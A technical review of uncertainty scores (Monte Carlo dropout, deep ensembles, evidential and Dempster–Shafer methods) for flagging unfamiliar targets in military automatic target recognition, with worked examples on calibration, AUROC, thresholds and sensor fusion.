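# Uncertainty Scores for Flagging Unfamiliar Military Targets: Monte Carlo Dropout, Deep Ensembles and Evidential Networks

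## How an uncertainty score is meant to flag an unfamiliar target

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and name objects of military interest in sensor images. The images may come from a video camera, an infrared sensor or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture by combining the echoes received along the path of a moving platform. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, divide the work into two stages. Detection picks out the patches of a large scene that may hold a target, and classification then assigns each patch a category, sometimes down to the exact model. Among other things, they expect a good system to cope with new target categories and unfamiliar imaging conditions. An ordinary classifier cannot cope with new categories because it gives every patch a name from a fixed list.

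An uncertainty score is a second output that is supposed to rise when the object is not on the list, so that the system can withhold the name or pass the image to a person. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks are three ways of producing such a score, and defence research programmes have promoted all three. Judging them requires being clear about what the score is supposed to do, because researchers have tested it against several goals that sometimes conflict.

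### Why an unlisted vehicle gets a listed name

Take a recogniser trained on three vehicles: the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier and the ZIL-131 truck. An image passes through the layers of the network, and the last layer produces one raw score per vehicle, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over the classes on the list. Suppose the logits are 4 for the T-72, 1 for the BTR-70 and 0 for the ZIL-131. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The probabilities always sum to one. The T-72 has the highest, so the recogniser outputs that class.

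The exponential in this formula grows fast, so raising the T-72 logit from 4 to 6 raises its probability from 0.936 to 0.991. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −1, −4 and −5 give exactly the same three probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. A patch showing an unfamiliar target that barely resembles any of the three classes can therefore get the same T-72 probability of 0.936 as a patch that strongly activates the network.

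The formula also has no option for "none of these". In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) showed a photograph of rocks that an image classifier labelled as a baseball because nothing on its list fit better. A developer can add an "other" class and fill it with trees, civilian cars and other objects, but Bendale and Boult point out that nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown object.

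The obvious remedy is to distrust the answer when the largest probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tried this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and their method has been the standard of comparison ever since. It works better than one would expect from the formula, because misclassified and unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones. Bendale and Boult objected that such a threshold rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce uncertain predictions.

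### A tank in snow, a lookalike and a stack of containers

Three kinds of surprise can reach the recogniser, and an operator would want something different from the score in each.

A T-72 may appear under snow and camouflage netting when all the training images showed bare vehicles on dry ground. The T-72 is still one of the recogniser's classes, so this is a distribution shift without a new class, known as covariate shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a dog in a raincoat. The operator wants a low uncertainty score if the recogniser still reports a T-72, since a flag would only waste someone's time, but a high score if the snow makes it report a ZIL-131.

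Now suppose the vehicle is a T-62, an older tank with a hull and turret similar to a T-72's. The recogniser has no correct name for it, so any name it reports is wrong, and the uncertainty score should be high. Specialists in radar recognition call such a vehicle a confuser. The T-62 is hard to flag because it has most of the features that make a T-72 recognisable. Bendale and Boult's method, which measures how far a network's internal responses lie from those typical of the reported class, has the same difficulty. They warned that an image of an unlisted shark species may produce responses too similar to those for a listed species to be rejected.

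Finally, suppose the detection stage forwards an image of a stack of shipping containers. The score should be high for this too. Such objects are often easy to flag, but not always. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91 percent.

In benchmarks, unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are harder to flag than those that look nothing like it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more uncertain than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorted unfamiliar images into "near" and "far" groups. For a network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the top-probability baseline reached 0.76 on near images and 0.85 on far ones. Some of that gap is built in,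 because the paper assigned the ImageNet groups according to how well existing detectors performed on each collection. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it grouped images by content instead, and the gap was smaller, at 0.88 against 0.91.

An uncertainty score may be higher for a familiar target in unusual conditions, such as a snow-covered tank, than for a new type of target. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tried to separate the effect of a new class from the effect of new conditions. It tested nine detectors on 13 networks, using 31,807 images of 637 classes that were absent from the ImageNet list but gathered in the same way, so that little apart from the class was new. Against ordinary ImageNet photographs, the top-probability baseline had an AUROC of 0.798. When altered versions of the same familiar classes replaced those photographs, the AUROC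 fell to 0.555 for corrupted photographs, 0.480 for artistic renditions and 0.464 for sketches. A value below 0.5 means that familiar objects in an unusual style tended to score as more suspicious than objects of a new class. Most of the newer detectors did worse still. None of the nine was Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble or an evidential network. A military detector that behaved like this would tend to flag familiar T-72s in snow and miss unfamiliar T-62s in good weather.

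Whether that counts as failure depends on the goal. Yang and colleagues distinguish new-class detection, which should raise an alarm only for objects missing from the list, from failure detection, which should raise one whenever the reported name is wrong, whatever the reason. The T-62 should raise an alarm under both. The snow-covered T-72 should raise one only under failure detection, and only if the recogniser has misnamed it. Judged by failure detection, the plain baseline did much better, scoring 0.869 on ordinary photographs and between 0.761 and 0.808 on the altered ones, and none of the other eight detectors beat it. Failure detection suits an operator, who mostly cares about wrong names, while new-class detection is more useful to an intelligence analyst looking for a new enemy vehicle.

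Whether a target counts as a new class or as a known class seen in new conditions also depends on which classes the recogniser lists. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles. A cat could be a new class or an unusual member of the class "animal". Similarly, a T-62 is an unfamiliar target for a recogniser that lists the T-72, but an unusual example of a known class for one that lists "tank". Anyone testing a score has to decide which targets count as new classes before counting its successes.

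### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The theory behind the three methods starts from a distinction between two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. If a BTR-70 and a ZIL-131 look the same when seen nose-on through haze, more such images will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more of the relevant data would reduce it. Uncertainty about the T-62 is epistemic because the recogniser was never trained on it. The terms came from risk analysis and reliability engineering, and machine learning researchers adopted them in the 2010s.

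*JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra measurements can lower aleatoric uncertainty, which is often called "irreducible", because they change the problem. For example, a second look at the smudge from the side may show what it is.

The standard measure of total doubt is predictive entropy, which is low when one class holds nearly all the probability and high when the classes share it evenly:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

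The entropy of the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 is 0.27. An even split between two vehicles gives 0.69, and an even split among all three gives 1.10, the maximum for three classes. Entropy does not show where the uncertainty comes from. An even split between BTR-70 and ZIL-131 might mean that the view is ambiguous, or that the network was trained on too few images from that angle to tell them apart.

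To separate the two, researchers compare several versions of a model, all of which fit the training data. The uncertainty comes from the image if every version splits its probability between the same two vehicles, and from the model if the versions confidently predict different vehicles. Mutual information is the part of predictive entropy that comes from this disagreement, and the rest is the average entropy of the individual versions. In principle, a T-62 should therefore raise the mutual information even where an ambiguous view of a listed vehicle would not, which is why epistemic uncertainty seems the right signal for flagging unfamiliar targets.

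Recent papers question that reasoning. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split is self-contradictory as used in machine learning. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which all the uncertainty is epistemic by the mutual-information measure. No amount of further data from the deployment distribution reduces that uncertainty, but a single observation obtained in a different way removes it all. The T-62 case is similar. More images of the three listed vehicles would give the recogniser no information about the T-62, but a few labelled images of that tank might be enough.

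The most important practical objection is that flagging unfamiliar inputs and measuring epistemic uncertainty are separate tasks. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) works out the best possible score for each. Mutual information estimates how much worse the model's prediction is than the best achievable prediction for that image. The best score for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is the likelihood of the image among unfamiliar inputs divided by its likelihood among familiar ones. This ratio does not involve the model's errors. The paper also tests fourteen methods on image sets in which many people had labelled each picture, and some methods near the top on one task came out near the bottom on another. The ratio also depends on which unfamiliar objects will turn up, which a military user seldom knows beforehand. A method can therefore estimate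 epistemic uncertainty rather well but flag unfamiliar inputs poorly, so its performance at flagging them has to be measured directly.

### Calibration is not detection

Programme documents and papers often report a different virtue, calibration. A recogniser is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that of all the vehicles it names with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent really are what it reports. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

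ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95 percent and its accuracy is 90 percent. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70 percent and its accuracy is 60 percent. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

A low calibration error is weak evidence that the score will flag unfamiliar targets. Testers normally compute it on listed vehicles only, and a recogniser that is perfectly calibrated on those may still identify an unlisted T-62 as a T-72 with 95 percent confidence. Good calibration also does not guarantee that the score separates reliable identifications from unreliable ones. A recogniser that is right 80 percent of the time and assigns 80 percent confidence to every image has a calibration error of zero, but its score is useless for flagging because it never varies.

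An overconfident classifier can also be good at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91 percent, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for telling the noise from real digits, because the real digits mostly scored higher still. An alarm requires a difference between familiar and unfamiliar scores, plus a threshold in the right place between them.

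### From a ranking to an alarm

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones without fixing a threshold. To draw the curve, a tester moves the threshold across the full range of scores and plots, at each setting, the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. The area under the curve summarizes the results across all settings. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale on which 0.8 to 0.9 is "Good" and anything higher is "Excellent", though they called the scale debatable.

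A system in use has one threshold, often set so that 95 percent of familiar images held back from training score below it. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines the false positive rate at 95 percent as the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts at that threshold. Readers comparing papers should check the definition, because *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports two opposite ones in use. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use the same name for the share of *familiar* inputs flagged when the system catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

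In a hypothetical surveillance flight that produces 1,000 detections, 980 are vehicles on the list and 20 are unfamiliar. The threshold accepts 95 percent of the known vehicles and half of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicles | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Unfamiliar targets | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

The operator gets 59 flags, and about five in six are false. The classifier labels another ten unfamiliar targets as listed vehicles without flagging them, so the operator has no way to distinguish them from the 931 known vehicles that also went unflagged.

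The AUROC of such a score could still look good. If familiar and unfamiliar scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this operating point corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. With curves of other shapes, it could be as high as 0.975. AUROC can be this high because most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag 20, 40 or 70 percent of known vehicles. AUROC also does not depend on how rare unfamiliar targets are. If the 1,000 detections included 2 unfamiliar targets instead of 20, AUROC would stay the same, but the operator would face about 50 false flags for each unfamiliar target caught.

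Real detectors behave like this. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a method that adjusts softmax probabilities to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, its AUROC was 0.899. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, it missed 50.9 percent of the house numbers, almost the same proportion as in the example. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3 percent of the images from Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection. The Tiny ImageNet figure matches the result that made ODIN well known. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reported that ODIN cut the miss rate on Tiny ImageNet to 4.3 percent, from 34.7 percent for the softmax baseline. Both of ODIN's miss rates are correct, but a buyer who had seen only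 the one for Tiny ImageNet would have greatly underestimated how many house numbers it misses.

Moving the threshold can catch more unfamiliar images, but it also flags more familiar ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also set the threshold using a separate collection of unfamiliar images, and ODIN then missed 17 percent of the house numbers and flagged 19.6 percent of the familiar images. On the surveillance flight, those rates would mean catching about 17 of the 20 unfamiliar targets and raising about 190 false flags. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people are available to look at flagged images and on what happens to a target that nobody looks at.

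It is unfair for a tester to choose the threshold after seeing the unfamiliar objects in the test, because a deployed system gets no such chance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask for one threshold, fixed beforehand and used for every test collection. A detector's good results can also depend on the particular collections used to build it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports a detector whose miss rate on an ImageNet benchmark was 4.98 percent as usually measured and 35.32 percent on held-out data. At those rates, it would miss about one of 20 unfamiliar targets in the first case and about seven in the second. False flags on known vehicles can also increase. If snow pushes a fifth of these vehicles over a threshold chosen in summer, the number of false flags rises from 49 to 196.

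The question for Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks is therefore whether unfamiliar targets, and not familiar ones, raise the score above a threshold fixed in advance, which is narrower than whether the score measures uncertainty.

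## How Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles compute uncertainty

Measuring disagreement requires several versions of a model that all fit the training data. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout creates these versions by randomly switching off parts of one network, while a deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately. Both methods can approximate a calculation that is recommended in Bayesian statistics but that nobody can carry out for a large network, although researchers disagree about how well.

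### The Bayesian model average

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The three-vehicle recogniser might have ten million of them, and a vast number of settings would name the training images correctly. Ordinary training settles on one. The Bayesian approach keeps them all. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, which favours the settings that fit the training data better. The prediction for a new image is an average over every possible network:

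p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the image, y a class, D the training data and w one setting of the weights. The softmax probability from a network with those weights is p(y | x, w), and p(w | D) is the posterior. The result is called the Bayesian model average. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) point out in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the equation is uncontroversial, since it follows from the basic rules of probability.

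Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that under them the network gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 that an image shows a T-72. The average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 0.65. A developer who kept only the most probable setting would report 0.9 and miss the lower probabilities from the other two.

With ten million weights, the sum has too many terms to compute, since trying just two values for each weight would mean 2 to the power of ten million networks. The integral has no formula either, because the weights act through many layers of nonlinear functions. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, note that the posterior is also intractable. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the total probability of the training data, which is another integral over all the weights. The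 usual approach is to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, draw a few settings of the weights from it and average their predictions.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Researchers originally used dropout to stop networks from overfitting, which means memorising the training images instead of learning features that carry over to new ones. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, turned it into an uncertainty method with one change, which comes after training:

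1. During training, the network switches off each unit at random with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. A unit that is off outputs zero. Each image gets a fresh random selection.
2. Developers normally disable dropout once training ends and rescale the weights to compensate. In MC dropout they leave it on.
3. The same image goes through the network T times, each time with different units off, which yields T lists of class probabilities.
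4. The average of the lists is the prediction, and their spread is the measure of uncertainty.

The method needs no retraining if the developers already used dropout. Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated it on a digit classifier by rotating an image of a 1 in twelve steps and running 100 passes at each. The classifier labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. The outputs for the two images labelled as 5 varied widely from pass to pass, so a user would have had good reason to ask a person for the label. However, a rotated 1 is still a listed class in an unusual pose, so it resembles the snow-covered T-72 more than the T-62.

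In the last layer, the T-72 logit is a sum of contributions from individual units, and its spread comes from randomly dropping some of them on each pass. Suppose the logit equals 4, the dropout rate is 0.5, and the network doubles the output of the surviving units to keep the average unchanged. If four units contribute 1 each, the logit ranges from 0 to 8 over the passes, with a standard deviation of 2. If 400 units contribute 0.01 each, the standard deviation is 0.2. With dropout in this layer alone, the spread reflects how many units contribute to the logit and how evenly they do so, and a T-62 that produces the same activations as a T-72 gets the same spread.

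### Why dropout might count as Bayesian

Gal and Ghahramani's main contribution was an argument for reading this spread as Bayesian uncertainty. It rests on variational inference, a technique that picks a manageable family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance and is zero when two distributions are identical. Nobody can compute the distance to the posterior directly, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising

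L(q) = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

where q is the approximating distribution and E_q an average over settings drawn from it. The first term rewards settings that explain the training data. The second penalises q for straying from the prior.

For dropout, the family consists of weight matrices whose columns are randomly set to zero:

W = M · diag(z)

M holds the learned weights, and each entry of z is 1 if the corresponding unit stays on and 0 if it is off. Drawing from this q is the same as applying dropout (*Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, 2015). The loss at each training step therefore estimates the first term from one random draw. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, acts as the second term. On this account, training a network with dropout and weight decay fits an approximate posterior.

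The argument requires dropout before every layer of weights, but Gal and Ghahramani's own digit classifier had dropout only before its last fully connected layer, which they described as the usual practice for image networks. A layer without dropout uses the same weights on every pass, so in such a network the averaging covers only a small part of the weights. Weight decay also has to match the prior. Its strength is tied to the probability of keeping a unit, the number of training examples, the assumed noise in the data and how quickly the user expects the function to vary. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy therefore also chooses a prior unintentionally.

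In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani also assume a large number of hidden units and describe the weights with pairs of narrow bell curves, one centred on the learned values and the other on zero. In real dropout these curves have no width, and as the width shrinks to zero the KL term goes to infinity. They get round this by setting the width to the rounding precision of computer arithmetic, about 10⁻³³ in a high-precision format, so that the KL term becomes a large constant with no effect on the best weights. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) objects that a distribution concentrated on isolated points leaves the objective undefined, which makes standard variational inference impossible. If that is right, the claim that dropout training finds the closest approximation is no longer justified. The spread could still be useful, but that would have to be shown by experiment.

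Other critics object that a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but the dropout rate stays fixed at the value the developer chose. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating a whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The paper concedes that the result is "somewhat contrived", but a thousand matching measurements are normally much stronger evidence than one, and the method produces the same distribution for both.

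In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue fairly firmly that it is not. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function. Dropout can produce 1,024 versions of this model, one for each combination of weights switched on and off. None of them matched the true function, so the approximation gave the truth a probability of zero. This objection applies to any finite collection of models, including deep ensembles. Their more telling objection is that all 1,024 versions are the learned weights with some set to zero, so the pattern they form comes from the method and would look much the same whatever the data left uncertain.

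### Deep ensembles

Dropout can also be interpreted more simply as an average over many networks that share weights. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) found this interpretation more plausible than the Bayesian one when the dropout rate isn't fitted to the data, which led them to try averaging networks that don't share weights.

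The recipe for deep ensembles starts with the loss, which should be a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For example, if a hazy view turns out to be a BTR-70 in 70 percent of cases and a ZIL-131 in the rest, a model that gives the BTR-70 a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61 under the logarithmic rule, and one that gives it 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.93. Most classifiers already meet this requirement because they use cross-entropy loss, which is the same as the logarithmic rule.

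The developer then sets up M networks (five by default) with different random starting weights and trains each one separately on the full training set, shuffling the images differently each time. Older ensemble methods gave each member its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made results worse. The ensemble averages the members' class probabilities with equal weight.

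Developers can also add adversarial training, which is meant to keep predictions from changing abruptly near the training images. For each training image, the developer shifts every pixel by 1 percent of its range in the direction that would raise the loss, then trains on both the original and the altered image. This helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

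The intuition behind deep ensembles is that training can produce many different networks, depending on the initial weights. All the members must agree on inputs where the training images determine the answer, but they can disagree on other inputs, and the hope is that they will. In the original test, networks trained on digits were given images of letters. Predictive entropy on the letters rose much faster with the number of ensemble members than with the number of dropout passes, and MC dropout remained highly confident about some letters.

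Because common scoring rules are convex, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the members. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) describes this guarantee for El Niño forecasts. If two networks give the correct vehicle probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their logarithmic losses average 0.40, while the loss of their mean, 0.7, is 0.36. The guarantee holds only if the correct vehicle is on the list of classes, so it does not cover an unlisted vehicle such as a T-62.

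### The dispute over whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called deep ensembles "non-Bayesian" because they saw an ensemble as a way to combine models into a stronger one, which can help when no single setting of the weights is correct. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting is correct and spreads probability across settings only because there is not yet enough data to identify it.

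Wilson and Izmailov disagreed. They argued that the members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture and differ only in their trained weights, so with enough data they should converge on one explanation, as a posterior does. They also argued that the goal is to estimate the integral well, which does not require copying the posterior accurately. Networks from the same region of good solutions tend to make similar predictions, so sampling many of them adds little to the estimate, while a network from a different region can add a lot. On a small regression problem, they obtained a nearly exact answer from 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than a standard variational method (not MC dropout), which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data.

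Later papers mostly argue about the conditions under which ensembles count as Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats an ensemble as approximate Bayesian inference that replaces the posterior with equal spikes at several locally best settings. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* counters that even an infinite number of members would not reproduce the true posterior, because every member sits at a local peak. Ensembles are therefore not Bayesian in the classical sense, though the paper adds that methods with better theoretical guarantees have failed to beat them. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) goes further than any earlier defence, showing that an ensemble performs an exact Bayesian average if the prior is itself learned from the data. A strict Bayesian could object that a prior should be chosen before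 seeing the data.

Whether these methods are truly Bayesian matters less for flagging unfamiliar targets than the long dispute over it suggests. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observed that even an exact Bayesian average is not guaranteed to be robust when the inputs change. For example, if every plausible setting of the weights classifies a T-62 as a T-72, their average will too.

### Mutual information, and the mistake that every member shares

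Both methods end with several lists of class probabilities, and the same formula turns them into a measure of disagreement. With M members or passes, where pₘ is the list from number m and H is entropy,

MI = H( (1/M) Σₘ pₘ ) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the individual predictions. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, interpret it as how much we would learn about the weights from the image's true label. If all plausible networks make the same prediction, knowing the label would not help us choose between them, so the mutual information is zero.

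Three members and three classes are enough to show how it behaves:

| Output of the three members | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gives one third to each class | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each member gives probability 1 to a different class | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Every member gives 0.98 to the same wrong class and 0.01 to each of the others | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

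Predictive entropy is 1.10 in both the first row, where the image is ambiguous, and the second, where the networks lack knowledge. Only mutual information distinguishes the two cases. Partial disagreement among the members also raises mutual information. If two members give the T-72 a probability of 0.98 and one gives the ZIL-131 a probability of 0.98, the predictive entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is 0.58.

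For a military user, the failure that matters is a mistake that all the members share. Suppose the image shows a T-62 and all three members give the T-72 a probability of 0.98. The predictive entropy is 0.11, the same as a clear picture of a real T-72 would produce, and the mutual information is zero. No threshold on either score could flag this T-62 without also flagging every real T-72 that produced the same outputs.

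Using a different measure of spread does not help. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so both are low when the average prediction is confident. Some researchers use the variance of the class probabilities across passes, which Smith and Gal show is roughly proportional to mutual information. This variance is also zero when all the members give the same output.

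In the original ensemble experiment, networks trained on digits were shown letters. They agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more about letters that looked less like digits. This pattern helps flag stacks of containers but not confusers, which resemble known targets. It is unsurprising because the networks learned from the same images with the same architecture and loss. If the features that separate a T-72 from a truck are also present on a T-62, a new random start is not particularly likely to make a network treat the T-62 differently.

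### Choosing the rate, the placement and the number of versions

The dropout rate affects the score. For fixed weights, the variance of a logit in the last layer is proportional to r / (1 − r), where r is the rate. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore triples the standard deviation, even though the network has learned nothing new. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) also states that higher rates increase the uncertainty. Training can offset some of this effect by adjusting the weights. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on a small regression problem and found the uncertainty almost indistinguishable by the end of training, but a comparison of two similar rates on about 200 data points is weak evidence that the choice of rate doesn't matter.

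Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates from 0.005 to 0.5, depending on the network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used 0.1 for their dropout comparison on digits after 0.5 did worse. According to Le Folgoc and colleagues, users typically choose the rate by hand to optimise a measure such as accuracy. Accuracy on listed vehicles is a poor guide here, because the best rate for identifying a listed T-72 may not be the best for flagging an unlisted T-62.

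The placement of dropout determines which parts of the network vary between passes. With dropout only before the last layer, every pass uses the same image features. If the earlier layers produce the same features for a T-62 and a T-72, later randomness cannot distinguish them. Dropout throughout the network lets the passes differ more and comes closer to what the variational argument requires. Ensembles do not require a choice of where to place dropout, and they also work with architectures that have none.

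Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but thought 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. Extra passes reduce sampling noise without changing the underlying distribution. Too few passes make the mutual information too low on average, and with a single pass it is always zero. With M passes or ensemble members, the mutual information cannot exceed ln M, which is 0.69 for two and 1.61 for five. A threshold set with one number of passes or members may therefore be wrong for another.

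The first few members of an ensemble provide most of the gain in accuracy. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error of 22.2 percent with one network, 19.1 percent with five and 18.7 percent with ten. Training compute and memory grow in proportion to the number of members, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so few developers go far beyond five. These error rates cover only images from classes the networks were trained to recognize. An extra member helps flag a confuser, which belongs to none of the trained classes, only if its prediction differs from those of the other members.

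## Dempster–Shafer evidence theory in military sensor fusion

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image, whereas an evidential network makes a single prediction that includes a measure of ignorance. The idea comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began as a method of statistical inference in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Researchers soon used the theory to combine reports from different sensors, as Lowrance and Garvey did in *Evidential Reasoning* (1983), and within a few years they were applying it to military target identification.

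Users of Dempster–Shafer theory have long disagreed about how to handle contradictory sensor readings. This matters for unfamiliar targets because a vehicle that isn't on the list of possible targets can cause such contradictions.

### Masses on sets of identities

Suppose a radar can distinguish tanks from trucks but not a T-72 from a T-62. If it has to report a probability for each vehicle type, it must divide the probability of a tank between the two. An even split then looks the same whether the radar can't distinguish the tanks or has real evidence that they are equally likely. Dempster–Shafer theory allows the radar to assign belief to the pair without dividing it between them.

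The frame of discernment is the list of possible identities, here initially the T-72, T-62, BTR-70 and ZIL-131. Each sensor divides a total mass of 1 among subsets of the frame. In *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion*, written for Australia's defence science agency, El-Mahassni and White (2015) define the mass m(X) as the share of the evidence that supports the set X without supporting any smaller part of it. Mass on the whole frame represents ignorance because it rules out none of the listed identities.

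Two sums over the masses give a lower and an upper limit on the support for a set:

bel(X) = Σ m(Y), over every non-empty Y contained in X

pl(X) = Σ m(Y), over every Y that overlaps X

Belief counts only the evidence that implies X, while plausibility counts all the evidence compatible with X. If the radar puts 0.7 on {T-72, T-62} and 0.3 on the whole frame, the T-72 and the ZIL-131 both have a belief of 0, but the T-72 has a plausibility of 1 and the ZIL-131 has a plausibility of 0.3.

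Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the identities that the two sets have in common:

m(X) = (1 / (1 − κ)) × Σ m₁(Y) m₂(Z), over all pairs with Y ∩ Z = X

κ = Σ m₁(Y) m₂(Z), over all pairs with Y ∩ Z = ∅

The conflict κ is the sum of all products of masses whose sets have no identity in common. Dividing by 1 − κ discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so that they sum to one.

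Now add an infrared sensor that puts 0.6 on the T-72 and 0.4 on the whole frame:

| | Infrared: T-72 (0.6) | Infrared: whole frame (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: T-72 or T-62 (0.7) | T-72: 0.42 | T-72 or T-62: 0.28 |
| Radar: whole frame (0.3) | T-72: 0.18 | Whole frame: 0.12 |

Every pair of sets overlaps, so κ is zero and no rescaling is needed. The combined masses are 0.60 on the T-72, 0.28 on the pair of tanks and 0.12 on the whole frame. Belief in the T-72 rises from 0 to 0.60, and the plausibility of the T-62 falls from 1 to 0.40.

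If the infrared sensor had assigned its 0.6 to the ZIL-131 instead, the conflict would have been 0.42. Dempster's rule would have discarded that conflict and returned 0.48 for the two tanks, 0.31 for the truck and 0.21 for the whole frame. An operator who saw only those numbers would see what looks like ordinary uncertainty and would not know how much of the evidence was contradictory.

### The argument with Bayesian fusion

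The best-known early case for using the theory in target identification came from Hughes Aircraft, an American defence contractor. In *Shafer-dempster reasoning with applications to multisensor target identification systems*, Bogler (1987) granted that Bayes' rule is provably optimal when all sensors report at the same level of detail, but argued that they often don't. Bogler's sensors included a radar warning receiver, a television sighting unit and an infrared search-and-track sensor. A warning receiver might only narrow an aircraft down to the types that carry a certain radar, while a television picture might show the exact type.

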